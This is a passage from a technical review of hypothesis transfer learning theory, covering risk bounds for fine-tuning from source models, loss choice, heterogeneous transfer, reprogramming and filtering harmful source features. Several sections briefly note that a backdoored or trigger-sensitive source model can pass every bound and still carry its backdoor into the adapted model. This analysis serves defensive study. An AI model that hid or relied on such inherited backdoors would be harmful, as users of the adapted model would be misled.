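Clipping stops the bound from growing without limit as the source gets worse, and the bound falls back to the order 1/(nλ) that holds without a source. The theorem limits the error in an estimate of risk, not the risk itself, which can be high even when the estimate is accurate. On its own, it therefore doesn't establish Kuzborskij and Orabona's conclusion that the algorithm resists negative transfer. C must also grow with the source's largest output, so even occasional extreme outputs loosen the bound.

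The theorem is more useful as a reason for choosing how much to trust the source by leave-one-out error. In the earlier example with ten normally distributed samples, a learner that uses this error to choose between k = 0 and k = 10 will usually choose correctly. It will use the source about 82% of the time when d = 0.3, where the source helps, and about 14% of the time when d = 1, where the source is harmful.

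A developer can compute the leave-one-out error exactly and can estimate R(f⁰) by testing the source model on the target examples. The hidden constant still makes it hard to get a numerical bound from the theorem. The theorem also controls only the average squared gap, so the limit on the gap becomes much looser at high confidence. Going from 95% to 99.95% confidence makes the limit ten times larger.

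### Fast learning from a good source

The 2013 theorem takes one source at full strength, so a learner has no way to exclude a bad one. Kuzborskij and Orabona (2018), in *Fast Rates by Transferring from Auxiliary Hypotheses*, made this criticism of their own earlier work and analysed predictors of the form

h(x) = w·x + β₁f₁(x) + … + βₘfₘ(x)

with m source predictors. A weight of zero removes a source, and a negative weight can make use of one that is systematically wrong. The loss must be smooth and non-negative, but it doesn't have to be convex. The penalty on w must be strongly convex, as the ridge penalty is.

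Let R⁰ be the target risk of the weighted combination of sources, and let ρ limit the size of the weights β. Leaving out constants and the terms for the confidence level, the true risk exceeds the training error by at most about

(1/√n) (R⁰/λ + √(R⁰ρ/λ)) + (1/n) √(ρ/λ)

With a bad combination, the first part dominates, and halving the gap takes four times as many target examples. With a good one, the second part dominates until n reaches about 1/R⁰, and doubling the examples halves the gap. If R⁰ is 0.01, this faster rate lasts for roughly the first hundred examples, depending on the constants. After that, the gap shrinks at the ordinary rate but remains smaller than it would be with a bad source.

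If R⁰ is zero, the training error equals the true risk with probability one, because a correction of zero already has no loss and no penalty, so the learner returns the source combination unchanged. R⁰ can be zero with the squared hinge loss, which is zero whenever a prediction is right by a wide enough margin. It can also be zero when a backdoored source model gets every ordinary target example right. The theorem then applies in full, but the returned model still has the backdoor.

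A second theorem bounds excess risk relative to the best predictor that adds a correction of limited size to the source combination. In the worst case this excess falls only as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many examples, while for a perfect source it falls as 1/n. This comparison can hide negative transfer. Suppose the true target weights are (3, 1), the source weights are (−3, 1), and the squared length of the correction can be at most 10. A learner without the source can reach the true weights, whose squared length is exactly 10. A learner that uses the source at full strength would need the correction (6, 0), whose squared length is 36. Its excess risk relative to the predictors it can reach can go to zero while it still performs worse than a learner trained from scratch.

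Kuzborskij and Orabona suggest choosing the source weights by minimising the bound on the risk, with the source's error on the target training set in place of R⁰. This is possible because R⁰ depends only on the source model and the target task. Domain adaptation, where the learner has the source data, uses different bounds. In the general form given by Wu and He, the target error is at most the sum of the source error, a measure of how much the two data distributions differ, and some further terms. Someone who has only downloaded a model can't estimate that difference, and collecting more target labels doesn't shrink it. But some of these bounds are useful when there are no target labels at all, and R⁰ therefore can't be estimated.

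### Choosing what to learn from the source

Adding a correction to the source's prediction is only one way to use it. Du, Singh and colleagues (2016), in *Hypothesis Transfer Learning via Transformation Functions*, let the user choose a function G that combines the source prediction with an auxiliary function the learner fits:

target(x) = G(source(x), auxiliary(x))

"Offset" transfer adds the source and the auxiliary function, and "scale" transfer multiplies them. A third choice ignores the source and returns the auxiliary function alone, which is ordinary learning. The user picks G based on prior knowledge of how the tasks are related. The learner then converts each target label into a label for the auxiliary function, fits that function and combines it with the source.

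The aim is to replace a hard problem with an easier one. In one of Du and colleagues' examples, the source function is sin(4πx) and the target function is sin(4πx) + 4πx. Learning the target from scratch requires fitting a wave, but learning its offset from the source requires fitting only the straight line 4πx.

Du and colleagues prove how much this helps for kernel smoothing, which predicts by averaging the labels of nearby examples. Let s measure how smooth a function is, from just above 0 for very jagged functions to nearly 1 for smooth ones, and let p be the number of input dimensions. The excess risk is then of the order

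N^(−2s₀/(2s₀+p)) + n^(−2s₁/(2s₁+p))

where N is the number of source examples, s₀ is the smoothness of the source function and s₁ that of the auxiliary function. Without transfer, the rate is the second term with the smoothness of the target function in place of s₁. For example, with one input dimension, a target of smoothness ¼ needs eight times as much data to halve the excess risk. If the auxiliary function has smoothness ½, its term needs only four times as much.

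A source can be bad in two ways here. If its function is jagged and the target is smooth, the offset is jagged too, so transfer makes an easy problem harder. If the source model is a poor estimate of its own function, the first term is large, and more target data doesn't reduce it. The matching theorem for kernel ridge regression covers a method that fits a penalised linear model on a large fixed set of non-linear features. In that theorem, more target data even multiplies the source's estimation error. In a typical case (with the theorem's two exponents both ½), doubling the target data would require more than 16 times as much source data to keep that term from growing. This bound may be too pessimistic, since the learner can correct some of the source model's errors when it fits the offset. A developer can't compute either bound, because the smoothness values and the constants are unknown.

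In the experiments, transfer sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. On data from robot arms, with 320 source examples, the best transfer method had a mean squared error of 0.052 with 40 target examples, compared with 0.063 for the best method that used only the target data. With 320 target examples, the errors were 0.041 and 0.040, so transfer no longer helped. With only ten target examples, one transfer method averaged 0.146, while kernel ridge regression on the target data alone averaged 0.080.

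In another test, Du and colleagues predicted people's reaction times from brain scans, using scans of other people as the source. A model trained only on the other people did much worse than predicting the average reaction time (an R² of −0.88), and so did one trained on all the data together (−0.59). Offset transfer reached 0.108, about the same as a model trained only on the target person's data (0.104), and its results varied less. It put an adjustable weight on the source prediction, so cross-validation could reduce that weight when the source was misleading.

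Du and colleagues gave only upper bounds, which don't show whether another method could do better. *Fixed-Gaussian Spectral Algorithms* (2025) derives minimax rates, the best that any method can achieve in the worst case, for transfer when the relation between inputs and answers changes. Its general procedure also uses a transformation function, and is equivalent to biased regularisation when that function is an offset.

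### Confident mistakes and the choice of loss

Squared loss is convenient for proofs, but most classifiers are trained with other losses. *Hypothesis Transfer Learning with Surrogate Classification Losses* (Aghbalou and Staerman, 2023) uses stability to compare several of them. As the source gets worse, the bound for the exponential loss deteriorates quickly, while the bounds for the logistic loss and the closely related softplus loss stay capped.

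The difference comes from how strongly each loss penalizes a confident mistake. Let z be the classifier's score multiplied by the correct label (+1 or −1), so that z is negative when the classifier is wrong. The exponential loss is e^(−z) and the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−z)). If the source model makes a mistake with z = −5, the exponential loss is about 148 and the logistic loss is about 5. The size of the slope determines how much the example influences the correction. At z = −5, it is about 148 for the exponential loss and just under 1 for the logistic loss. At z = −10, it is about 22,000 for the exponential loss and still below 1 for the logistic loss.

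Suppose a source model classifies 99 of 100 target examples correctly with z = 2 and gets the last one wrong with z = −5. Its average logistic loss is 0.18, much better than the 0.69 of a model that always outputs zero, which is equivalent to having no source. But its average exponential loss is 1.62, worse than the zero model's 1.0.

The one bad example can also distort the correction. The penalised loss after training can't exceed the loss with no correction, so λ‖w‖² is at most the source's average loss on the target examples. This limits the correction's squared length, ‖w‖², to 1.62/λ with the exponential loss and 0.18/λ with the logistic loss. Leaving out the bad example would lower the first limit to about 0.14/λ. Stability bounds measure this sensitivity to single examples. Training with the exponential loss may therefore worsen predictions on the other 99 examples to reduce the error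 on one.

A developer can calculate the source's average loss before any training, which is worth doing because ordinary accuracy would not reveal this problem. But a capped loss also has a drawback. If the confident mistake is the only target example that exposes a serious defect, the logistic loss gives the learner a weaker training signal to correct it.

### Sources that are accurate but fragile

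The theorems so far measure a source by its performance on ordinary inputs. *Adversarially Robust Hypothesis Transfer Learning* (Wang and Arora, 2024) instead uses the robust loss, the worst loss an attacker can cause by changing an input within set limits. As before, the learner adds a correction to a fixed source, but it now minimises the average robust loss on the target examples plus a penalty.

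The result resembles Kuzborskij and Orabona's but uses robust losses throughout. If the source has a low robust loss on the target task, the gap between training and true robust loss falls as 1/n. Otherwise, it falls as 1/√n. The excess robust risk falls as 1/n for a near-perfect source but only as 1/n^(1/4) in general.

By this standard, a source model can be excellent on ordinary examples and still be bad. Suppose a linear source model has 3,072 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who changes every input by 0.03 in the worst direction shifts the score by about 0.92. Even if the model classified every ordinary image correctly, the attacker could reverse every answer if the scores all lay between −0.9 and 0.9. The ImageNet models that Zhang, Sang and colleagues tested would presumably also count as bad sources.

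This is the only theorem discussed here that deals directly with an inherited weakness. Its proof allows the set of attacks to include large changes to the input or a list of image transformations, so the set could include the yellow square from Salman and colleagues' experiments. But the developer has to specify the set in advance, so the bound, like a counterfactual test, doesn't cover a trigger that nobody has thought of.

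Calculating the bound is harder too. The training robust loss requires finding the worst allowed change to every target example. For a deep network, an attack algorithm may miss that change, which makes the measured loss too low. Wang and Arora also analysed a practical algorithm that starts from the source, takes gradient steps on attacked examples and applies the penalty after each step. Under strong regularisation, its bound on the gap is roughly 1/n plus a term that is proportional to the size of the allowed changes and remains however much target data is used.

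### What fails for large networks

Nearly all these theorems cover a fixed source model plus a separate correction, whereas full-network fine-tuning changes the source model itself. The correction is usually linear in the inputs or in a fixed set of kernel features. Wang and Arora extend their main bound to corrections from a two-layer network, but the network's output weights are random and never change.

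The other common problem is reliance on convexity. A convex loss with a strongly convex penalty has a single best solution, and leaving out one example moves it only slightly. A deep network has many solutions, and a small change in the data or the random seed can lead to a different one. Kuzborskij and Orabona's 2018 theorem and Wang and Arora's work don't need a convex loss, but their main results assume that the learner finds the exact minimum, which nobody can ensure for a large network. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, lists as unsolved both the extension of transfer theory from linear and similar models to modern architectures and the development of methods that work well when some sources are badly mismatched.

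Fixed-feature transfer is easier to analyse, but it needs a different theorem, since the source now supplies features instead of predictions. *On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning* (2025) proves one for linear features. The target error is at most of the order

A ν² + σ² q r / n

where ν is the distance between the source's features and the right ones, r is the number of features, q is the number of outputs and σ² is the noise variance. A depends on the target task. (A small term for the confidence level is left out.) Target data reduce the second term but not the first.

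Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, 10 features and one output, with σ² = 1 and Aν² = 0.05. Ignoring constants, the error is 0.05 + 10/n with the frozen features and about 1,000/n for least squares from scratch. With 2,000 examples, the error is 0.055 with the source and 0.5 without it. With 100,000, it is about 0.05 with the source and 0.01 without it. The two errors are equal at about 19,800 examples, but a developer can't calculate that point without knowing ν.

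*Beyond LoRA* (2026) gives a bound for deep networks in which every layer can change. After fine-tuning, the gap between training and true loss is at most the source network's own gap plus a term that depends on the sizes of the source weights and their updates. This term sums products taken across the layers, so it can become enormous. For 12 layers with source matrices of size 2 and updates of size 0.1, the sum is about 3,260 before the bound multiplies it by further constants, so the bound is uninformative for a loss between 0 and 1.

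Other recent papers study small networks in more detail. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) considers a source that indicates which inputs matter instead of what their weights should be. As a benchmark for gradient-based fine-tuning, it uses the penalty

λ ( Σ |wᵢ| over inputs the source ignored + (1/α) Σ |wᵢ| over inputs the source used )

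With α = 1, the source has no influence, and larger values make it easier for the learner to use the source's inputs. If the source relied on the wrong inputs, a large α lets in noise through them. The best α gives a sharper bound but depends on which inputs matter, so choosing it poses the same problem as choosing k for a single number.

Which weights the penalty covers also matters. In Boursier and Flammarion's simulations, L2-SP learned the new feature well only because the penalty left some parameters free. The unused hidden unit started near zero, so it could turn in any direction with little penalty, and the network could then increase the unit's output weight, which L2-SP did not penalize. They also tried about a dozen penalty strengths and kept the best. Their good results therefore depended on knowing where the source model needed to change and on having a way to test how much.

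A single weight on the source also works poorly when the source is good for some inputs and bad for others. With the forest-camera model that fails at night, any single weight would either underuse the model on day photographs or carry over too many of its errors on night ones. *Tessellation Localized Transfer learning for nonparametric regression* (2026) proposes a method that transfers from the source only where it helps. This could reduce a defect confined to one group of inputs, as long as the target data contain enough examples of that group.

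### Letting validation data decide

One type of guarantee does carry over to large networks, because it doesn't depend on the training method. The developer trains several candidates, including one that doesn't use the source, and chooses the one with the lowest error on held-out target examples. Du and colleagues prove that including the candidate trained without the source keeps the chosen model's excess risk of the same order as without transfer. This allows a constant factor, so the excess risk could still be, say, twice as high.

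A standard calculation gives an explicit limit for error rates. With M candidates and n independent validation examples, the chosen model's error rate exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

2 √( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. For two candidates, 1,000 validation examples and δ = 0.05, this is 9.4 percentage points. With 20 candidates it is 11.6 points, so trying more options costs little. With 10,000 examples, the limit for 20 candidates falls to 3.7 points. The calculation ignores the fact that related models often make the same errors, so the real loss is usually much smaller. Setting aside validation data does leave less for training, which is expensive when there are only a few dozen labels.

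*Context-Constrained Transfer Learning for Tabular Foundation Models via Data Distillation* (2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for large pre-trained models that make predictions from tables of data. Its procedure chooses between predictors that use extra source data and one that uses only the target data. Apart from validation error, the chosen predictor can't be much worse than the target-only one. But the target-only predictor runs on the same pre-trained model, so the theorem protects against a bad source table but not against harm from pre-training. To protect against that harm, the candidates would have to include a model trained from scratch.

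Some methods build the safeguard into the learner instead, such as the one in *Residual Feature Integration is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer* (2025), which has its own worst-case guarantee. *Reweighting for Transfer Classification* (2026) covers the case where the learner still has the source data and can weight each example separately. For a kernel classifier, under assumptions about the target task, a selector that checks its choice on target data learns at the same rate as a learner without the source, up to a logarithmic factor, however bad the source is.

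The same paper shows that a method can avoid harm from a source and still make poor use of it. It constructs a class of problems in which giving the source examples positive weights and keeping their original labels works poorly, however the learner chooses the weights. If there are at most half as many target examples as source examples, the worst-case risk of this approach is exponentially higher than that of the best unrestricted method. In an extreme case, where all the source labels are reversed, a learner that can flip the labels would have a perfect source, but one that can only lower the examples' weight could learn nothing from them.

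## What changes when source and target differ in their inputs or labels?

The guarantees for hypothesis transfer depend on how well the source model performs on the target task, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) also stresses. This performance is defined only if the source model accepts the target's inputs and outputs the target's labels. A large general model rarely meets both conditions. An ImageNet classifier assigns images to 1,000 everyday classes, none of which is "fractured wrist". A language model takes text, while a bank may want to predict defaults from a table of 40 numbers.

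*A Recent Survey of Heterogeneous Transfer Learning* (Bao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) calls transfer heterogeneous when the source and target have different features or label sets. It notes that source data matching the target's features can be impossible or too expensive to collect. Features can also change over time. *Open-Set Heterogeneous Domain Adaptation* (Pham, Wang and colleagues) gives the example of medical records, where the ICD-10 coding system retired old terms and introduced new ones. A model trained on ICD-9 codes has no weights for the new terms.

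Heterogeneous hypothesis transfer needs a map between the two tasks. The map might turn a row of a table into a sentence, or replace the answers "poodle" and "Labrador" with "dog". The map can introduce errors even when the source model is correct.

### How the errors add up

Let f(x) be the source model's answer for input x, s(x) the correct source label, m the label map and y the correct target label. If f(x) = s(x) and m(s(x)) = y, the combined answer m(f(x)) is correct. It can be wrong only if one of these conditions fails, so

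error ≤ Pr[f(x) ≠ s(x)] + Pr[m(s(x)) ≠ y]

Suppose a source model names the species in photographs from a British forest, and the target task is to tell native species from introduced ones. The source model is wrong on 10% of the photographs. The developer has also wrongly listed grey squirrels, which appear in 20% of the photographs, as native. The combined error is at most 30%. It reaches 30% if the source model's mistakes all involve other animals and all change the final answer. It could be as low as 10% if the source model mistakes half the grey squirrels for some other introduced species, because the two errors cancel on those photographs.

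Target examples can correct the map. About ten of 50 labelled photographs will show grey squirrels, which is enough to reveal the wrong entry. Correcting that entry lowers the limit to 10%.

The remaining error comes from the source model, and a better map can remove only some of it. If the model labels every muntjac (an introduced deer) "dog", and no dogs live in the forest, mapping "dog" to "introduced" solves the problem. If it confuses muntjac with native roe deer, no label map can separate them. The lowest error that any label map can reach is

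1 − Σₛ max_y Pr[f(x) = s and the correct target label is y]

because the best map gives each source answer s its most common target label. Suppose the answer "roe deer" covers ten photographs in every hundred, of which seven show native deer and three show muntjac. The best map still gets those three wrong, however many target examples the developer collects. More examples only make it likelier that the developer finds the best map. A majority vote among five labelled photographs with this source answer picks the wrong target label about 16% of the time, and among 25 about 2% of the time.

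The limit for choosing among M candidates on validation data also applies to label maps. With K source answers and C target labels, there are M = C^K possible maps. For ten species, two target labels and 1,000 validation examples, the map with the fewest errors on those examples has a true error rate at most 14.6 percentage points above that of the best map, with 95% confidence. With 1,000 source answers, reaching the same 14.6-point limit would take about 66,000 examples, though in practice most of those answers would rarely occur. The size of the source model doesn't affect the limit, because the model's weights stay fixed.

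### Semantic mapping

When the features differ, one can try to work out which new features correspond to which old ones. Ye, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Rectify Heterogeneous Models with Semantic Mapping*, did this for linear classifiers. Features shared by both tasks keep their source weights. For the others, the method needs a cost Qᵢⱼ that measures how much new feature i differs from old feature j. For words, this could be the distance between their word vectors. The method then solves an optimal transport problem, which finds the cheapest way to move a fixed amount of "mass" from one set of features to another:

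minimise Σ Tᵢⱼ Qᵢⱼ

Here Tᵢⱼ is the mass that moves between old feature j and new feature i. In the simplest version, each of the d₁ old features sends out 1/d₁ and each of the d₂ new features receives 1/d₂. The starting weights for the new features are

W⁰ = d₂ T Ŵ

where Ŵ holds the old weights, so each new feature starts with a weighted average of old ones. Suppose that two old words have weights 3 and −1. Of three new words, one resembles the first, one resembles the second and one is halfway between them. Their starting weights are 3, −1 and 1. The learner then refines these weights on a few target examples, with a penalty on the squared distance from W⁰, as in biased regularisation.

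This map can also carry over defects. It must move all of each old feature's mass to the new features, so if the source model relied on a misleading word, that word's weight goes to the closest new words, even if they are only slightly similar.

Ye and colleagues also developed a version that multiplies each mapped weight by a scale fitted to the target examples. The scale can shrink a weight or reverse its sign. This version also penalizes large scales, so if a new feature never varies in the target examples, its scale shrinks with every round of fitting and its weight is gradually removed. With a mapped weight of 2 and both penalty strengths set to 1, each round multiplies the scale by 0.8, leaving about a tenth of it after ten rounds. Shared features have no such scale, so a shared feature that never varies keeps its source weight, as with L2-SP.

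If nobody knows how the features correspond, the method describes each unshared feature by the few shared features that best reconstruct it, and treats features with similar descriptions as similar. Calculating these descriptions for the old features requires source data, so a developer who has only the weights can't do it. The source model's owner can calculate them once and publish them with the model, which keeps the raw data private.

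The same method can match classes by using the columns of the weight matrix instead of its rows. *Heterogeneous Few-Shot Model Rectification With Semantic Mapping* (Ye, Zhan and colleagues, 2021) develops the approach further for tasks with little training data.

The theorem in the 2018 paper assumes that source and target have the same features. As in Kuzborskij and Orabona's work, it shows that the gap between training and true risk shrinks faster when the source model does well on the target. The theorem also applies to mapped weights if the developer fixes the map before using the labelled target examples, because the mapped weights then count as an ordinary source model. However, the theorem doesn't show how good the mapped model will be, and it doesn't cover the versions that fit the scales or the map to the same examples.

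### Model reprogramming

Model reprogramming leaves the source model's weights unchanged and learns a change to its inputs, along with a map from its labels to the target labels. For example, a developer can place a 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit in the middle of a 224 × 224 frame, a common input size for ImageNet models. The developer assigns some of the 1,000 ImageNet classes to each digit and adds up their probabilities. Gradient descent adjusts the frame's pixels, which are the same for every digit image, until the model gives the right classes high probabilities. The ImageNet classes don't have to look like the digits they stand for.

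Feng Liu, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Melbourne whose group works on reprogramming, counts it as a form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning. In the digit example, the frame has 148,176 adjustable numbers, far fewer than the millions of weights in a typical image network, but still too many for the simple limit on label maps to be useful. If each number can take 256 values, keeping the limit to 10 percentage points would require about 164 million labelled examples. Reprogramming can work well with far fewer, but this calculation can't guarantee that it will.

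A reprogrammed model still contains every defect of the source model, but whether a defect affects the target task depends on the frame and the label map. Salman and colleagues found that a yellow circle pushes an ImageNet model towards "tennis ball". If a fruit classifier used "tennis ball" to stand for "lemon", a yellow circle would presumably push it towards "lemon". Leaving "tennis ball" unassigned might weaken the effect. A developer who knows about a defect can avoid the source classes it affects most. This is harder with a new last layer, because that layer uses all the features.

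### Learning from several source models with few examples

Few-shot hypothesis adaptation uses trained source models and a handful of labelled target examples, but no source data. Zhong, Chi and colleagues (2024) argue in *HiFE* that a well-trained source model may fit the source data too closely to transfer well. They combine its features with those of several deliberately undertrained models, which did worse on the source task but improved the combined model's results on the target. This fits Hedges's finding that the best model on the source task is often not the best one to transfer.

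HiFE deals with overfitting to the source, so it doesn't by itself map between different features or labels. A developer would also need the weaker models, which providers have little reason to release. Early checkpoints of the source model might work instead, if they are available.

### Why alignment needs labels

Most research on heterogeneous transfer assumes access to the source data. Of the 42 key references that Bao and colleagues list by type of method, 31 are for methods that transfer source data or features computed from it, and the other 11 are for methods that transfer a model.

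*Transfer Learning with Heterogeneous Feature Spaces in Linear Regression* (2026) covers sources that lack some of the target's features. It also describes an earlier method for the opposite case, where the target lacks some of the source's features. That method uses the source data to learn how to estimate the missing features, which works only if the features are related in a similar way in both tasks. Suppose the answer is x₁ + x₂, the target data contain only x₁, and x₂ is about 0.5x₁ in the source data. The method then predicts 1.5x₁. If x₂ is about −0.5x₁ in the target, the right prediction is 0.5x₁, so the method is wrong even though the source model's weights are perfect.

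When source and target data are both available, a common approach is to map the inputs into a shared space where the two sets look alike. But this can match the wrong classes. Suppose both tasks have equal numbers of healthy and sick patients, and each class forms a tight cluster. A map can align the clusters perfectly while putting the source's healthy patients on top of the target's sick ones, and vice versa. A classifier that labels every source patient correctly will then get every target patient wrong. Detecting the swap requires labelled target examples, though a few are enough.

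Transfer without target labels therefore needs an extra assumption about how the tasks are related, for which Pham and colleagues cite Liu, Zhang and Lu (2020). An "unsupervised knowledge transfer theorem" gives conditions under which the transferred knowledge is correct, and linear monotonic maps satisfy them. A monotonic map changes the values but keeps (or consistently reverses) their order. Suppose one bank records income and another records savings, and the risk of default falls as either rises. A map that sends low incomes to low savings then keeps risky customers together. Without labels, the second bank can't check that risk falls as savings rise, so it has to assume this.

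The method built on this theorem chooses its maps using the angles between subspaces, the sets of directions in which each dataset varies. It keeps the angles between the mapped source and target close to those between the originals, so that the maps preserve information about how the two are related. It then transfers knowledge along a smooth path between the mapped subspaces. It did better than existing methods on ten tasks made from five public datasets, covering cancer detection, credit assessment and text classification. It uses labelled source data, so it isn't hypothesis transfer in the strict sense.

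*Semi-Supervised Heterogeneous Domain Adaptation: Theory and Algorithms* (2023) assumes a few labelled target examples, many unlabelled ones and labelled source data. Roughly speaking, its theory is that the unlabelled and source data narrow down the classifiers worth considering, so fewer labels are needed to choose among them. Under the bound for choosing a classifier on validation data, going from a million candidates to 100 cuts the number of labelled examples needed by about half. But if the source data is misleading, the narrowing could exclude the best classifier and cause negative transfer.

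### When the target has new classes

Pham and colleagues consider a harder case, in which the features differ and the target also has classes that the source lacks. In their example, the source contains digital heart recordings (electrocardiograms), and the target contains paper ones, some showing rare abnormalities that are missing from the source. The model has to label these "unknown". They prove that the target error is at most

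λ E_source + (U_target − λ U_source) + √2 λ C (√D₁ + √D₂)

Here λ is the share of target inputs that belong to known classes, E_source is the source error and C is the largest possible loss. If the loss is the error rate, then C = 1 and U is the share of inputs that the model does not label "unknown". D₁ measures how much source inputs and target inputs from known classes differ in the shared space. D₂ measures the same difference for inputs together with their labels. Both use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when they don't overlap.

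If 90% of target inputs are from known classes and the model never answers "unknown", the middle term is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points, which is the share of inputs from new classes. If the model answers "unknown" for every input from a new class and for no other input, the term is zero.

The bound is loose unless the alignment is very good. Suppose the source error is 5%, the middle term is 3 points, D₁ is 0.01 and D₂ is 0.04. The last term is then about 38 points, and the bound is about 46%.

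D₂ is large when the clusters are swapped, even if D₁ is zero. Reducing D₂ requires some knowledge of the target labels, so Pham and colleagues consider labelled target data essential for avoiding negative transfer. But they prove a bound without D₂ for cases where source and target share the same features and the same input always has the same label. In those cases, unlabelled target data can be enough.

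Since labels are scarce, Pham and colleagues use a model's own guesses as labels for the remaining target data. A second theorem adds a penalty for errors in these guesses and a term for the limited amount of data. More target examples reduce the data term and can improve the guesses, but they don't remove a real difference between the tasks.

The table lists what each approach needs. Only the first three are hypothesis transfer in the strict sense, because they can work without source data.

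| Approach | What it handles | Source data | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic mapping (Ye and colleagues) | Different features | Not needed if the features already have descriptions | A few |
| Model reprogramming | Different inputs and labels | Not needed | Some |
| HiFE (Zhong and colleagues) | Shifted inputs, few labels | Not needed, but takes several source models | A few |
| Unsupervised transfer theorem | Different features | Needed | None |
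| Semi-supervised theory | Different features | Needed | A few, plus unlabelled data |
| Open-set theory (Pham and colleagues) | Different features, new target classes | Needed | A few, plus unlabelled data |

### Does any bound cover fine-tuning a large model?

No published bound appears to give a useful guarantee for fine-tuning a large model when the source and target have different features or label sets. Each existing theorem covers part of the problem. Some, including those in *Hypothesis Transfer Learning with Surrogate Classification Losses*, assume that both tasks have the same two classes.

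*Learning Bound for Parameter Transfer Learning* (2016) allows the source and target label sets to differ. The source supplies a parameter, such as a set of features, and the learner fits new weights on the target. This resembles fixed-feature transfer more than full fine-tuning. The bound compares the learner with the best predictor that uses the source's ideal parameter, so it can hide negative transfer, as Kuzborskij and Orabona's bound on excess risk can.

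Pham and colleagues' second theorem allows the maps and the classifier to be neural networks, but it requires source data, and the last term of its error bound grows with the networks' complexity. If the complexity measure is one million and there are 10,000 target examples, that term is about 30 before constants, far above the maximum possible error rate of 1. The bound in *Beyond LoRA* has a similar problem.

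*Model merging is secretly certifiable* (2026) combines existing models instead of fine-tuning one, so the gap between training error and true error doesn't depend on the size of the base network. The paper reports the first non-trivial guarantees for learning from as few as 100 examples with models as large as Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion weights. But merging usually requires models with the same architecture, so it doesn't provide a way to map one kind of input to another. A small gap between training error and true error also doesn't rule out negative transfer.

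Validation against a model trained from scratch still works, whatever map the developer used. Ang, in *Theoretical and algorithmic foundation of transfer learning*, describes the theory of transfer for foundation models as underdeveloped. Ang's doctoral project is looking at when knowledge can usefully move between very different domains, such as from natural language to tables. (Adding a type of input that was missing from pre-training has a partial answer in methods that learn a correction alongside the source model.)

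### The Melbourne programme

A project led by Liu at the University of Melbourne aims, in part, to close this gap. The Australian Research Council's *DE24 NIT statements* (2023) list A$436,847 for the project, "Trustworthy Hypothesis Transfer Learning", with funding from 2024. Two of its main aims are to develop a framework for heterogeneous hypothesis transfer with theoretical guarantees and a method to "disinherit" the risks of pre-trained models, which would address inherited defects directly. Its other main aim is a new measure of how far source and target distributions differ, based on fuzzy relations, which hold to a degree instead of being true or false.

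Some of the group's related theory is older than the grant, including the semi-supervised theory and a 2021 paper that used fuzzy relations to transfer from several sources with different features. Both are listed on Dr Feng Liu's University of Melbourne staff profile. Work published since the grant began includes HiFE, which Liu co-authored, and the two reprogramming papers. Liu's website also lists a CVPR 2026 highlight paper on adapting black-box models. These methods address parts of the problem, but Liu's news list has no announcement of a general framework for heterogeneous transfer or a general method for removing inherited risks.

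The staff profile also lists a 2026 research grant called "Certified Post-Training for Pre-Trained Models", which may be the Australian Research Council project that Liu announced in October 2025. The title suggests that the planned work is about guarantees for changes made to a model after pre-training. The group has already published a certification result in a paper on provable robustness on Liu's list, which appears to be Marchant and colleagues' work on disagreement. That work bounds a finished model's error on new data and doesn't cover the transfer itself.

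Liu's *Research Focus* lists hypothesis transfer as one of several topics on learning when data distributions change. Liu's current priorities are certified evaluation of language models and statistical hypothesis testing, where "hypothesis" means a claim about data rather than a predictor. The evaluation work covers safety, privacy leaks and whether a model has really unlearned something. Such tests could be useful for adapted models even without a theory of heterogeneous transfer, because they examine the finished model.

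## Can harmful knowledge be filtered out of a model's weights and features?

Some methods try to remove the harmful parts of a source and keep the rest, rather than keep the whole source and limit its influence. Each needs a signal of what is harmful, such as a training example that looks unlike the target data or a weight that the target task never uses. The signal matters because a filter can raise average accuracy without removing an inherited defect.

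### Source examples that don't fit the target

Filtering is most direct when the source data are available. Wang and colleagues, who formally defined negative transfer, built a filter for the domain-adversarial network in their experiments with product photographs. That network trains its features until a second network, the discriminator, can't tell source images from target images. This works only if every source image has a target counterpart with the same label. If a source photograph of a mug is labeled "stapler", the network will still match it to some target images and learn the wrong label for them.

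Their filter, the discriminator gate, gives each source image x with label y a weight in training:

ω(x, y) = P_T(x, y) / P_S(x, y) = D(x, y) / (1 − D(x, y))

P_T and P_S are the probabilities of that image and label in the target and source data, and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the pair came from the target. The second equality holds for an ideal discriminator. A pair that fits both datasets equally well has D = 0.5 and a weight of 1. If D is 0.2, the weight drops to 0.25. The discriminator receives the label as well as the image, so it can give the mislabelled mug a low weight even though the photograph looks normal.

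With the damaged source from the earlier experiment, the full method turned negative transfer into a small benefit. With labels on 10%, 30% and 50% of the target images, the gaps fell from +1.2, +8.9 and +18.8 points to −7.5, −2.2 and −0.8. With no target labels, the gate made almost no difference because the discriminator had no correct pairs to compare with. When the source was undamaged and closely resembled the target, so that there was nothing to filter, the gate lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

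The weights don't explain all of this, because the full method also trains the features to match images and labels jointly. Wang and colleagues tested the parts separately in four settings. Average accuracy was 61.7% with the original network, 66.0% with only the gate and 71.2% with the full method, compared with 65.2% from training on only the target data. In both settings with labels on 30% of the target images, the gate alone was less accurate than training on only the target data.

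An "oracle" that discarded every damaged image averaged 78.7%, so the gate was far from perfect. But when most of the source images were damaged, the full method did slightly better than the oracle, presumably because some damaged images still contained useful information.

Wang and colleagues confirmed that the gate gave lower weights to the examples they had deliberately damaged than to undamaged ones. But they measured only the trained model's average accuracy, not whether it had inherited a specific error. A developer who has downloaded a model without its training data also can't use the gate, because they have no source examples to weight.

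### Shrinking the weakest features

A filter for features needs only the source model and the target data. In 2019, Xinyang Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Catastrophic Forgetting Meets Negative Transfer*, proposed Batch Spectral Shrinkage (BSS). At each training step, the network turns a batch of b images into a matrix F with one column of features per image. A singular value decomposition splits F into independent directions, each with a strength called its singular value. BSS adds a penalty on the k smallest:

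L_BSS = η (σ₋₁² + σ₋₂² + … + σ₋ₖ²)

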